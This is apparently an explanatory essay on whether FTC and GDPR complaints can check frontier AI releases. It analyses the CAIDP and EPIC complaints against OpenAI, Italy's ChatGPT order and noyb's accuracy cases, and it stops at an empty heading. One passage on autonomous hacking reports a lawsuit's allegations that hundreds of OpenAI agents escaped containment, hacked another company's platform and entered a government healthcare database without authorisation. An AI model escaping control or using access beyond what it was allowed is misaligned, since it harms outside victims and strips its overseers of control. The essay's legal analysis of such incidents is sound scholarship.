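# Administrative Complaints as a Check on Frontier AI Releases

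## What is an administrative complaint against an AI company?

An administrative complaint is a request to a public authority to investigate a company and enforce existing law against it. Consumer groups, business rivals and private individuals have long filed such complaints about ordinary goods and services. Since 2023 campaigners have also filed them against the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some campaigners also ask the authority to stop a release, the step at which a company makes a model available to the public or to paying customers.

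Two events on 30 March 2023 show that administrative action against an AI company can range from a request to an immediate order. In Washington, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research organisation, filed a complaint titled *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched about two weeks earlier. In Rome, the Garante, Italy's privacy authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy until ChatGPT complied with privacy law. The order took effect immediately, as the news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

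### Two kinds of authority

The FTC is a consumer protection authority that polices how companies treat the people who buy or use their products. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It also forbids unfair practices, meaning conduct likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

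The Garante is a data protection authority, a public body that enforces privacy law in a country or region. It mainly enforces the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers personal data. For an AI company, personal data can include the text used to train a model, users' conversations with the model, and what it generates about real people. Canada and many other countries have similar authorities that enforce their own privacy laws.

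Neither kind of authority licenses AI models or has a general mandate over AI safety. A complainant with a different concern about a model still has to frame it as a violation of consumer or privacy law.

### Who may complain, and at what cost

Anyone may complain to the FTC. Under its procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), a person can complain through a website, by telephone, or in a signed statement that names the company and describes the alleged violation. The rules don't require the complainant to be a customer or to have suffered harm. The FTC's public list of petitions includes one from People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals seeking action over advertisements for a mouse trap, one from Monsanto about milk advertising that concerned cows treated with a growth hormone, and one from Common Sense Media in 2007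 asking for an investigation into the release of the video game *Manhunt 2*. The main limit is that the FTC acts only in the public interest and doesn't take up purely private disputes.

The right to complain is narrower under the GDPR. *Chapter VIII*, reproduced by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, lets a person complain about the processing of their own data, in particular to the authority where they live or work, or where the alleged infringement took place. A nonprofit active in data protection may file on the person's behalf, and member states may let such groups file without anyone's mandate. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), a report of an infringement that does not concern the reporter's own data is not a complaint. A group worried about a model in general can still write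 to a data protection authority, but to gain a complainant's rights it will usually need a person whose data the company has processed. For a popular chatbot, such a person is easy to find because every account holder has given the company some data.

CAIDP's filing is a fair specimen of what a campaigning group submits. It runs to 46 pages and follows the form of a court pleading: the parties, the FTC's jurisdiction, the facts, a legal analysis and a list of requests. CAIDP took much of the factual material from OpenAI's own technical report and system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. Besides the halt, CAIDP requested

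- independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment and throughout their life,
- compliance with the FTC's published guidance on AI before any further deployment,
- a public mechanism for reporting incidents with GPT-4,
- a new rule setting baseline standards for generative AI products.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, filed a second complaint against the company in October 2024. *In re OpenAI* (2024) sought an investigation, an injunction and deletion. These requests don't bind the FTC, which can take up one and ignore the rest, so a complainant loses little by asking for broad remedies.

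A European complaint can be much shorter. Under the 2025 procedural rules, a complaint about cross-border processing needs the complainant's name and contact details, enough information to help identify the company, and a description of the alleged infringement. A nonprofit also needs proof of its legal status and, if it acts for someone, of its mandate. National formalities such as language or signature still apply, but an authority may not require further information before it accepts the complaint.

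Under the GDPR, individuals can complain for free, but the authority may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The EU's Court of Justice has held that this exception covers complaints but that no fixed number of them counts as excessive, according to the law firm Hunton. Complaining to the FTC can take as little as a phone call. The main burden of a serious complaint is the work of writing it. Six people signed CAIDP's, including a general counsel and a research director.

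### Lawsuits, rulemaking petitions and own-initiative investigations

A person who files an administrative complaint asks an authority to act against a company. The authority decides whether to investigate, which allegations to pursue and whether to settle, and FTC rules expressly deny the complainant party status in any resulting proceeding. If the authority investigates, it does so at public expense and with powers that no private group has. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the claimant is a party who presents the evidence and chooses the claims, which a judge must resolve. The GDPR lets a person complain and sue at the same time, and the person may sue either where the company is established or where they live. Claims for compensation go to the courts.

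A rulemaking petition is a request for a new general rule, which would bind a whole industry, not just the company that prompted it. It gets more formal treatment than a complaint. Under the FTC's *Procedures for Responding to Petitions for Rulemaking* (2021), the petitioner must supply the text and substance of the proposed rule, the facts supporting it and any known facts against it. The agency then assigns a docket number, publishes the petition, takes public comments for 30 days and notifies the petitioner of the result. Under FTC rules, a complainant is entitled to none of this. CAIDP (2023), which had planned to file a petition alongside its complaint, later told the agency that it had not received even an acknowledgement of the complaint. Petitions can still be slow. The FTC received one on "drip pricing", or adding fees during a purchase, in December 2021 and granted it in November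 2023.

An authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative, without a complaint, often because of press coverage or a company's report of a data leak. The Garante's ChatGPT case began this way, ten days after a leak exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The FTC can also open an investigation at the request of the President, Congress or another agency, or on referral from a court, and certain senior staff have limited authority to open one themselves.

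### The stages of a case

*Filing* submits the allegation to the authority. *Screening* follows, and many cases can end there. The FTC's rules set no deadline for screening and don't require a reasoned answer to the complainant. In Europe, the authority that receives a complaint must also determine which authority should handle it. If the company processes data across borders, a single lead authority handles the case, determined by the location of the company's main European establishment. New procedural rules will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The receiving authority will then have two weeks to reject a cross-border complaint that lacks the required information, and six weeks to send an admissible one to the presumed lead authority unless it has already resolved the matter.

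The next step is often *informal contact*. Staff ask the company for documents or an explanation, and the company may answer voluntarily or change the practice. The new European rules formalize this step for complaints about individual rights, such as access to one's data or its erasure. If the authority has evidence that the infringement has ended, it can treat the complaint as having no further purpose, and the complainant has four weeks to object. A company might therefore end a complaint by fixing the problem for one person, but the lead authority can still investigate the same practice more widely.

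If cooperation fails or is not enough, the authority can issue a *compulsory demand for information*. In unfairness and deception cases, the FTC uses a civil investigative demand, often called a civil subpoena, which can require documents, written answers or testimony. A company may petition the agency to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. Data protection authorities can also order companies to hand over information.

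An *interim measure* is a temporary binding order made before an investigation ends. The two kinds of authority differ most at this stage. A data protection authority can temporarily limit processing by its own decision, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) identifies the ChatGPT order as such a limit. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the order bound OpenAI as soon as the company received it. The FTC generally has to persuade a court to grant a preliminary injunction.

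The case then reaches a *decision or settlement*, unless the authority closes it. Many FTC cases end in a consent order, in which a company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting a violation. Elsewhere a company may give an undertaking, a formal promise to change or stop something. Without a settlement, the FTC can begin its own administrative proceeding or go to court. A closed investigation can be reopened at any time. In European cross-border cases, the lead authority sends a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. The 2025 rules give it 15 months to do this after confirming that the case is its own, with extensions for complex matters, but a late decision is still valid.

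*Court review* is the last stage, where a company can challenge a binding decision. A court may annul the decision years after the events. European complainants can also go to court, because the new rules require that a cross-border complaint always lead to a decision a court can review. Complainants at the FTC have no comparable access because they are not parties.

### Why campaigners use this route

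An administrative complaint needs no new statute. When CAIDP filed its complaint, the EU's institutions had worked on the AI Act for nearly two years without passing it, and the United States had no general law on AI. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* that the European consumer organisation BEUC called for investigations of ChatGPT on the same day. BEUC's deputy director, Ursula Pachl, said that waiting for the AI Act was "not good enough". Niko Härting, a Berlin technology lawyer, told Meyer there was "no chance" of action by EU-level regulators while negotiations on the Act continued. Härting may well have been right about the EU level, but the Italian order came from a national authority using an existing privacy law. AI-specific statutes, including the EU AI Act, have their own complaint channels.

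Complaints also partly fill a regulatory gap. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine, but most countries do not require a developer to obtain a general licence before it releases a model, so opponents of a release have no approval hearing at which to object. CAIDP's founders wrote that they wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button" so that institutions and laws could catch up. In effect, they were asking an agency that normally acts against existing practices to provide a check before the next release.

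### Three tests

Whether complaints can check frontier AI releases depends first on what an authority can compel a company to do. Obtaining internal documents is useful but leaves the model on the market. Ordering the company to change a product goes further, and ordering it to withdraw a model or hold back its successor goes further still.

The next test is how long the agency takes to reach the first step that binds the company, counting from the filing of the complaint or from when the agency opens a case on its own initiative. Months may be reasonable for an inquiry into advertising but too slow for a model that its developer is about to replace.

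The hardest test to apply is what administrative complaints have changed, because an event that follows a complaint may have had another cause. CAIDP describes the FTC's later inquiry into OpenAI as the investigation it had requested, but the FTC generally keeps its investigations nonpublic and can open them without a complaint. The type of change also matters, because a developer can add an age check or a clearer privacy notice to a product already in use without delaying its next model.

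## Which harms from an AI model can these laws reach?

Neither the FTC Act nor the GDPR mentions AI models, so complainants depend on tests written for advertising, sales and the handling of personal data. These tests work well for harms such as a false privacy claim or a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a real person. They work less well for the dangers specific to frontier models, because those dangers mostly threaten people who aren't customers, and many have yet to cause harm.

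### The FTC's two tests

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) defined deception as a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they buy or do. If a company aims its marketing at a particular group, such as children, the FTC takes the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim actually misled anyone. It also doesn't have to prove a separate injury, because it treats consumers who would have chosen differently without the deception as injured.

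The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. A claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive, and fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline. But the agency generally ignores boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, as well as honest opinions whose limits consumers understand. Such boasts can be hard to distinguish from deceptive claims. The FTC once rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, because the seller's other claims were grossly exaggerated.

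A practice meets the three-part unfairness test if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh, even if no one made a false statement. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement, most cases involve financial harm. Unwarranted health and safety risks can also count, but emotional harm usually doesn't, and the FTC disregards "merely speculative" harm. According to a footnote, though, an injury can be substantial if it does a little harm to many people or raises a significant risk of concrete harm. As an example of a safety risk, the FTC cited a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given away razor blades in a way that could expose small children to them.

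When the FTC weighs benefits, it also considers the burdens of the remedy, including any loss of incentive to innovate. This caution follows a period in the 1970s when the FTC, as it later acknowledged in a speech, misused its unfairness power to legislate against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. In 1994 Congress wrote the cost-benefit test into the statute. The FTC can still treat public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for a finding.

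### CAIDP's complaint under the tests

CAIDP quoted both tests in its 2023 complaint but didn't apply them to GPT-4 element by element. More of its legal analysis concerned the FTC's earlier guidance on AI. Its evidence fits some elements much better than others.

On deception, CAIDP mainly argued that the FTC should treat a model's false answers as deceptive. But the test concerns how a seller misleads its customers, and OpenAI had warned on its website that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers. CAIDP had a stronger argument about OpenAI's claims for the product. It cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who suspected that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on questions already in its training data. If they were right, the published exam scores overstated the model's performance, which matters to buyers. An investigator with access to the training data could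 check their suspicion.

CAIDP also answered the point about warnings reasonably, by quoting OpenAI's own finding that errors can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models. A general warning may therefore help least when the product is usually right. Few ordinary users read a system card, so a disclosure there might not correct an impression they got from the product.

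CAIDP used OpenAI's published findings mainly as evidence that the company knew the risks, writing twice that it had released GPT-4 "with full knowledge" of them. It pointed to OpenAI's statements that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, produce content intended to mislead and lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack. OpenAI had also listed the proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons among the dangers. The company had asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race between developers. They predicted that a further six-month delay would reduce that effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

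Neither test requires intent, but a company's knowledge of a risk still helps a complainant. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew that consumers would need the missing information. Knowledge also makes it harder for the company to call the risk speculative. But OpenAI's candour undercuts any claim that it hid these risks. OpenAI also gave CAIDP more to use than a developer that published less would have. The law firm O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) pointed out that CAIDP faulted OpenAI for a lack of transparency while quoting extensively from two of its reports.

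Under the unfairness test, the evidence of injury ranged from harm that had already occurred to predictions of future harm. ChatGPT users' conversations had already leaked. Researchers at the security firm Check Point had demonstrated a complete infection using ChatGPT, from a phishing email to code that accepted remote commands. For weapons and "power-seeking" behaviour, CAIDP relied chiefly on OpenAI's warnings.

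Only some people could avoid the injury. A user can decline to use a chatbot or check its answers, but the target of a phishing email written with one can do neither. CAIDP's case was weakest on whether the harm outweighed the benefits. Its legal analysis hardly addressed what users gained from GPT-4, although the FTC would have had to weigh those gains before calling the release unfair.

CAIDP tried to strengthen its case by citing the OECD's AI principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI as "established public policies". The United States had endorsed the OECD principles, and more than 300 experts and 70 organisations had supported the guidelines. That probably isn't enough, because the FTC said in 1980 that it would rely heavily on a policy only if formal sources such as statutes or court decisions contained it. CAIDP itself noted the statutory limit in a footnote.

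CAIDP's argument about OpenAI's usage policy was stronger. In March 2023 the policy prohibited dozens of uses, including malware and scams, and required businesses in fields such as medicine and finance to give their customers a disclaimer. CAIDP saw this as an attempt to disclaim responsibility for known dangers. It cited guidance from the same month in which the FTC advised companies to build in durable safeguards and called mere warnings to customers "hardly sufficient". Guidance doesn't bind a company as a rule does, but a usage policy is a poor defence against injury to outsiders, such as scam victims, who never agreed to it. OpenAI could reply that it also trained the model to refuse and monitored for abuse, though it had described its mitigations as limited and "brittle".

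Neither deception nor unfairness easily supports the halt CAIDP requested. A company can usually cure a deception by correcting the claim. Unfairness could support restricting the product itself, but halting all further commercial deployment would also remove uses that harm nobody. O'Melveny doubted that the FTC had authority to grant everything CAIDP wanted. CAIDP's requests for independent assessment fit the alleged failures better, since they concern how OpenAI tests a product before selling it.

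### EPIC's argument about developers and third-party apps

EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) extended the case to products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the models and receive answers. They can also make custom versions of ChatGPT, and EPIC counted more than three million of these.

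EPIC argued that OpenAI gave these businesses the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive or injure consumers. A supplier can violate the FTC Act this way even if someone else deals with the customer. According to EPIC, app developers can't correct faults in the underlying model, and OpenAI neither verifies their security nor gives them enough information to judge where the model is reliable. EPIC cited My AI, the Snapchat chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. Snap warned users that the bot might be tricked into saying almost anything and apologised in advance. EPIC also cited property-search plugins. The estate agency Redfin found evidence that ChatGPT could filter listings in ways that violated US fair housing law, and EPIC said OpenAI withdrew the plugins a month after launch.

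EPIC's precedents included the FTC's 2008 case against CyberSpy, which sold software for secretly monitoring another person's computer. CyberSpy's customers did the spying, and their victims had bought nothing. The case helps a complainant show that the law can protect people who didn't buy the product, but CyberSpy's software had a much narrower purpose than a general model. The FTC might therefore need to show that OpenAI knew of a particular kind of misuse and left out a workable safeguard.

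EPIC handled unfairness more methodically than CAIDP had. The injuries it alleged included data leaks, identity theft and discrimination. It argued that people couldn't avoid them because they rarely know that a developer has collected their data from the web, and because removing data from a trained model can require retraining. On benefits, EPIC claimed that consumers would lose nothing of value if OpenAI adopted more protective practices. It went too far in suggesting that consumers gained nothing noticeable from the models. But its approach is still useful because it considers what consumers would lose if a safeguard were added, rather than the value of the whole product.

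Its best deception argument concerned OpenAI's express claim to users that its models don't store copies of the information they learn from. But researchers at Google DeepMind and five universities had got ChatGPT to reproduce large amounts of training data. OpenAI could answer that a model holds numerical weights, not a database of documents. The dispute would then depend on what a reasonable user understands by "store", and the FTC is used to answering questions of that kind.

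### What the GDPR requires of a model

The GDPR applies once a company within its scope processes personal data, and the company must be able to show that it complies. A complainant doesn't have to prove deception or injury.

The GDPR first requires a *legal basis* for processing personal data. Consent is the best known of the six it offers, but a developer can't realistically ask everyone whose name appears in billions of web pages. Developers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires a lawful interest, processing that is necessary to pursue it, and a finding that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that AI developers can use this basis in principle. It said authorities should decide case by case, considering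 what people could reasonably expect and how the developer limits the effect on them. The Board also said that trained models aren't always anonymous, so the GDPR can still apply to a model itself if someone can extract personal data from it. Health data, political opinions and other sensitive categories need a further exception, which is harder to find for data collected in bulk.

The European Commission proposed to ease these rules on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state expressly that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to the same balancing and to safeguards such as an unconditional right to object. It would also add a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt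 it, and they can change it first. It would do more to weaken complaints that training has no legal basis than complaints about what a model generates.

The most vivid complaints concern *accuracy*. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person more broadly. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside true details including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

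noyb's argument is short. Personal data must be accurate, a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors, and the law has no exception for systems that find this difficult. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't change that. The defence is that ChatGPT predicts likely text and doesn't purport to be a register of facts, and the GDPR does judge accuracy in light of the purpose of the processing. That defence is weak for a product that people use to look things up. Mr Holmen's case is also an easier fit for the GDPR than for the FTC Act, since he need not show that anyone bought anything because of the error.

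The *transparency* duty requires a company to tell people what it does with their data and why. If the company got the data from a source other than the people themselves, it may not have to contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort, but it must still protect their interests, for example by publishing the information. A developer therefore owes an explanation both to its users and to people whose data it has scraped. The duty doesn't require a developer to publish its model's size, design or dangerous capabilities, which CAIDP wanted OpenAI to disclose.

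*Data protection by design* applies both when a company decides how it will process data and while it does so. For a model, suitable measures could include filtering out personal details before training and testing whether users can extract them afterwards. The measures required depend on cost, available technology and the seriousness of the risk, so a complainant needs to identify a reasonable measure that the developer left out.

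### The assessment due before risky processing

The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technology. The company must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its protective measures. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the company must consult the authority before starting. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can use its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing.

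This duty is the closest these laws come to a safety check before release. The FTC's tests generally let a company sell first and answer for its conduct later, but this duty requires the company to examine the risk in advance and may require it to involve a regulator. The duty arises even before release, because training a model on personal data counts as processing.

This assessment is still a much weaker check than a licence. The company writes it and initially decides whether the remaining risk is high. The company doesn't have to publish the result, and one assessment can cover a set of similar operations, perhaps including several related models. Most importantly, the assessment concerns risks that arise from processing personal data, so a developer could produce an excellent one for a model that gives dangerous advice on making a pathogen.

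### Dangers specific to frontier models

The two US complaints treated catastrophic risk as peripheral. CAIDP conceded that existential risk lay outside the FTC's legal authority. EPIC called existential risks "far-flung" and criticised OpenAI's safety framework for concentrating on cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy instead of the bias and errors that consumers already faced. Neither group therefore had much reason to work out how the law would treat these dangers.

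If a model could help someone make a *biological or chemical weapon*, the victims couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, so that element of unfairness is met. The injury would be substantial, but its likelihood is in doubt. Much of the available evidence consists of general warnings. Four advocacy groups collected many of them in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. The groups quote Anthropic telling investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such a statement shows that the company takes the danger seriously, but not that a particular model is likely to cause a disaster. Test results showing that the model gives a novice substantial help would be much better evidence of a "significant risk of concrete harm".

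A developer would also blame the criminal who misused the model. The razor-blade settlement is a partial answer, since the danger there came from careless distribution but also depended on what a child did next. However, no court tested that theory because the case settled. Showing that the harm outweighs the benefits would be harder still, because knowledge that could help an attacker can also help a medical researcher. A complaint about a missing safeguard would therefore have a better chance than one about the release as a whole.

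The FTC might also leave weapons risks to other bodies. It once turned down a petition for fuller disclosure about aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise were already studying them. The GDPR offers little help with these risks, since dangerous instructions about a pathogen usually contain no personal data.

*Autonomous hacking by an unreleased model* fits these laws better, at least once it has happened. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. They also allege that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. If the allegations are true, the harm is not speculative, and the victims could not have avoided it. Poor containment has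 few benefits that could outweigh the harm, because OpenAI could have run the same test more securely.

It remains doubtful whether the FTC could show substantial injury *to consumers*. Theft of patients' records would be a much clearer case than a few hours of disruption at a software company. The FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham is a useful precedent, because a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that lax computer security can be an unfair practice. But Wyndham's victims were its own guests, while people harmed by an escaped agent may have no connection with its developer. The FTC Act can cover foreign victims if material conduct took place in the United States, so the location of the database wouldn't by itself determine whether the Act applies.

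The GDPR could also apply if an agent took personal data. A regulator would first have to establish that the incident fell within the law's territorial reach and that the developer was responsible for the agent's processing of the data, even though the developer hadn't intended it. Whether a developer is responsible for unintended processing is a largely new question. Even if the regulator established both points, the infringement would be the misuse of the data, not the loss of control over the model.

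For *models used only inside a company*, the consumer tests are much harder to meet. The company doesn't sell the model and may tell consumers nothing about it, in which case a deception claim lacks its first element. An unfairness claim needs actual or likely injury, and outsiders seldom have evidence of either before an incident. A model that speeds up the company's own AI research may alarm experts without injuring any consumer. The GDPR reaches further in one respect, because a company that trains a model on personal data needs a legal basis, and perhaps an impact assessment, whether or not it plans a release. Those duties don't address what the model might do to people outside the company.

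### Public safety promises as a deception case

However, developers also make public claims about safety, and complainants can avoid many of these obstacles by challenging those claims. A false promise to prevent a catastrophe can be illegal even if the law doesn't cover the catastrophe itself. Suppose a company announces that it tests every model for help with weapons before release, or that it keeps dangerous models securely contained. If the claim is false or has no reasonable basis, the FTC has to show that it would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something material, but not that a weapons attack is likely. Materiality is easier to show for safety claims, and the FTC treats injury as part of the same question.

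The deception theory could extend to omissions. A company that advertises strong safeguards but doesn't disclose a serious failure may leave a misleading impression, although the FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive. This matters for internal models because their secrecy would otherwise leave no representation to challenge, and a public claim about containment can provide one.

The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic looks compatible with this approach. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the agency had sent civil investigative demands to both companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connected the inquiry with scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. According to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026),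 which summarised Curi's reporting, the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. An investigator would need both sets of records to compare what a company promised with what it did. It is unclear from the requests which legal theory the FTC will pursue, if any.

The theory has its own limits. OpenAI's aim of "safe and beneficial" AI, which EPIC quoted, is probably too vague to prove false. A commitment to run a named test is much easier to check. Safety frameworks also tend to contain exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. And materiality could be hard to prove if the presumption fails, since containment may matter a great deal to a hospital choosing an AI supplier but not to someone who wants help with an email.

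The remedy is also limited, because the company could either keep its promise or withdraw it and carry on. Deception law doesn't set a minimum standard of safety, so a developer that makes few specific commitments has less to fear from it than one that makes many.

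## Can a complainant force an authority to act?

A complaint can meet every legal test and still get no response. In the United States, the complainant can almost never challenge this, because the courts let the FTC choose its own cases. In the European Union, a person whose data is involved can demand an answer and sue an authority that doesn't give one, but can't make it impose a particular penalty.

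### The FTC's freedom to decline

The FTC's rule on requests for action gives a complainant no right to an investigation or a decision, so the FTC broke no rule by making CAIDP wait a long time for an acknowledgement. The FTC may enter complaints in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, so a complaint the FTC ignores may still be useful to a state attorney general.

The FTC Act gives the agency similar discretion. The FTC can bring a case if it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law and thinks a proceeding would serve the public interest. Congress also "directed" the FTC to prevent unfair and deceptive practices, but courts don't usually read such general wording as a duty to pursue every violation.

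The leading case on agency inaction is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

Justice William Rehnquist's opinion rested mainly on the view that agencies are better placed than courts to decide which cases to pursue. Besides asking whether someone has broken the law, an agency must consider whether it would win and whether its limited staff would do more good on another case. Rehnquist also noted that an agency usually isn't coercing anyone when it declines to act, and that when it does act, it gives a court something definite to review. Finally, he compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice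 not to indict, which American law has long left to the executive.

The presumption has exceptions. Congress can specify in a statute when an agency must act. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency refused only because it wrongly believed it had no jurisdiction, or if it adopted a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounted to abdication. This offers little help to someone complaining about an AI model. The FTC can avoid a dispute over its reasons by giving none, and it has brought enough cases over exaggerated AI claims to rebut an accusation of abdication.

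In 2012 EPIC, which later complained about OpenAI, sued the FTC to make it enforce a consent order that Google had accepted the year before. EPIC argued that Google's plan to combine users' data across its services violated the order. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the suit without deciding whether EPIC was right, because enforcement was the FTC's choice. An appeals court affirmed within weeks. Since EPIC couldn't compel the agency to enforce an existing order, a complainant has little hope of compelling it to open a new case.

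Complainants also struggle to show standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court repeated that a person ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

A petition for a new rule gives its author slightly more leverage than a complaint does. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court distinguished an agency's refusal to make a rule from a refusal to enforce one, and reviewed the refusal to make a rule, though with great deference to the agency. A group that had standing and had filed a proper petition could therefore challenge the FTC for refusing to write the generative AI rule that CAIDP wanted. If the group won, the court would probably tell the FTC to reconsider or to explain its refusal better.

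The American approach is defensible. The FTC receives millions of consumer reports a year and couldn't write a reasoned decision on each. If every complainant could sue, the most litigious ones would set its priorities. But under this approach, outsiders can't tell whether the agency rejected a complaint on its merits, had no staff to pursue it or never read it.

### What a complainant can demand under the GDPR

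Article 57 of the GDPR requires a data protection authority to handle each complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". Article 77 gives people the right to complain and to be told about the complaint's progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them go to court if the authority doesn't handle the complaint or doesn't update them within three months, or to challenge a binding decision, including a rejection. Because the three-month deadline requires only an update, an authority may be able to meet it with a letter saying that the investigation continues.

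The right to sue over delay can still be useful. noyb, the privacy group behind two of the complaints about ChatGPT's false statements, complained about Spotify in January 2019 and later sued the Swedish authority for failing to decide the case. A Stockholm court sided with noyb in 2022. In June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The lawsuit probably hastened the decision, though the authority might have reached the same one eventually.

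In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a data protection authority's rejection of a complaint is subject to full judicial review. The national court must examine the facts and the law for itself, although the authority keeps some discretion over the remedy. The case began when two people asked the German credit agency SCHUFA to delete records of their past insolvency, and the data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected their complaints. The authority had compared a complaint to a petition, which would have limited a court to checking that the authority had considered the complaint and replied.

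A second case from Hesse, decided in September 2024, concerned that discretion. A savings bank employee had looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and obtained her written assurance that she hadn't copied the data or passed it on. The authority found an infringement but took no action against the bank, and the customer went to court to have the bank fined. The Court of Justice held that an authority must act if action is needed to remedy the infringement and secure compliance, but may exceptionally take no action if the company has already fixed the problem. It also held that the customer had no right to insist on a fine against the bank.

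Under these rulings, someone whom ChatGPT has falsely described as a criminal can have a judge decide whether the authority was wrong to reject their complaint. Getting the judge to make the authority ban the product would be much harder, because the complainant would have to show that no milder measure was enough. Correcting or blocking the false statement might resolve the complaint and leave the model on sale.

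Other countries give complainants less power. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, but its Court of Appeal ruled in 2023, in a case brought by Ben Delo, that the Information Commissioner may close a complaint without deciding whether an infringement occurred. In Canada the federal privacy commissioner must generally investigate a complaint, and the complainant can then take the company to the Federal Court.

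### How far must the authority investigate?

An authority can accept a complaint and still investigate only part of it. noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for those services. The Commission's draft decisions didn't examine some of the issues, including whether the company was processing sensitive data. Authorities in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board told the Commission to investigate further. The Commission asked the EU's General Court to annul those instructions, arguing that the Board had no power to give them.

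The General Court ruled against the Commission on 29 January 2025. It held that the Board, when it settles a dispute between authorities, can require the lead authority to widen its investigation and prepare a new draft decision. Otherwise a lead authority could keep an issue from its counterparts by leaving it out of the draft. The ruling helps complainants only indirectly, because the Board's instructions depended on objections from other authorities. It came more than six and a half years after the complaints and concerned only whether an investigation should take place.

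Anyone who complains about an AI company has a right to an answer but should expect a fine to be rare. noyb, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, used European Data Protection Board figures to calculate in January 2025 that 1.3% of the cases before EU authorities from 2018 to 2023 had ended in a fine. The figure needs some care because countries count cases differently, many complaints concern small matters such as an unanswered request for data, and some are unfounded. An authority can also order a company to change its conduct without fining it.

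### Presidential control of the FTC

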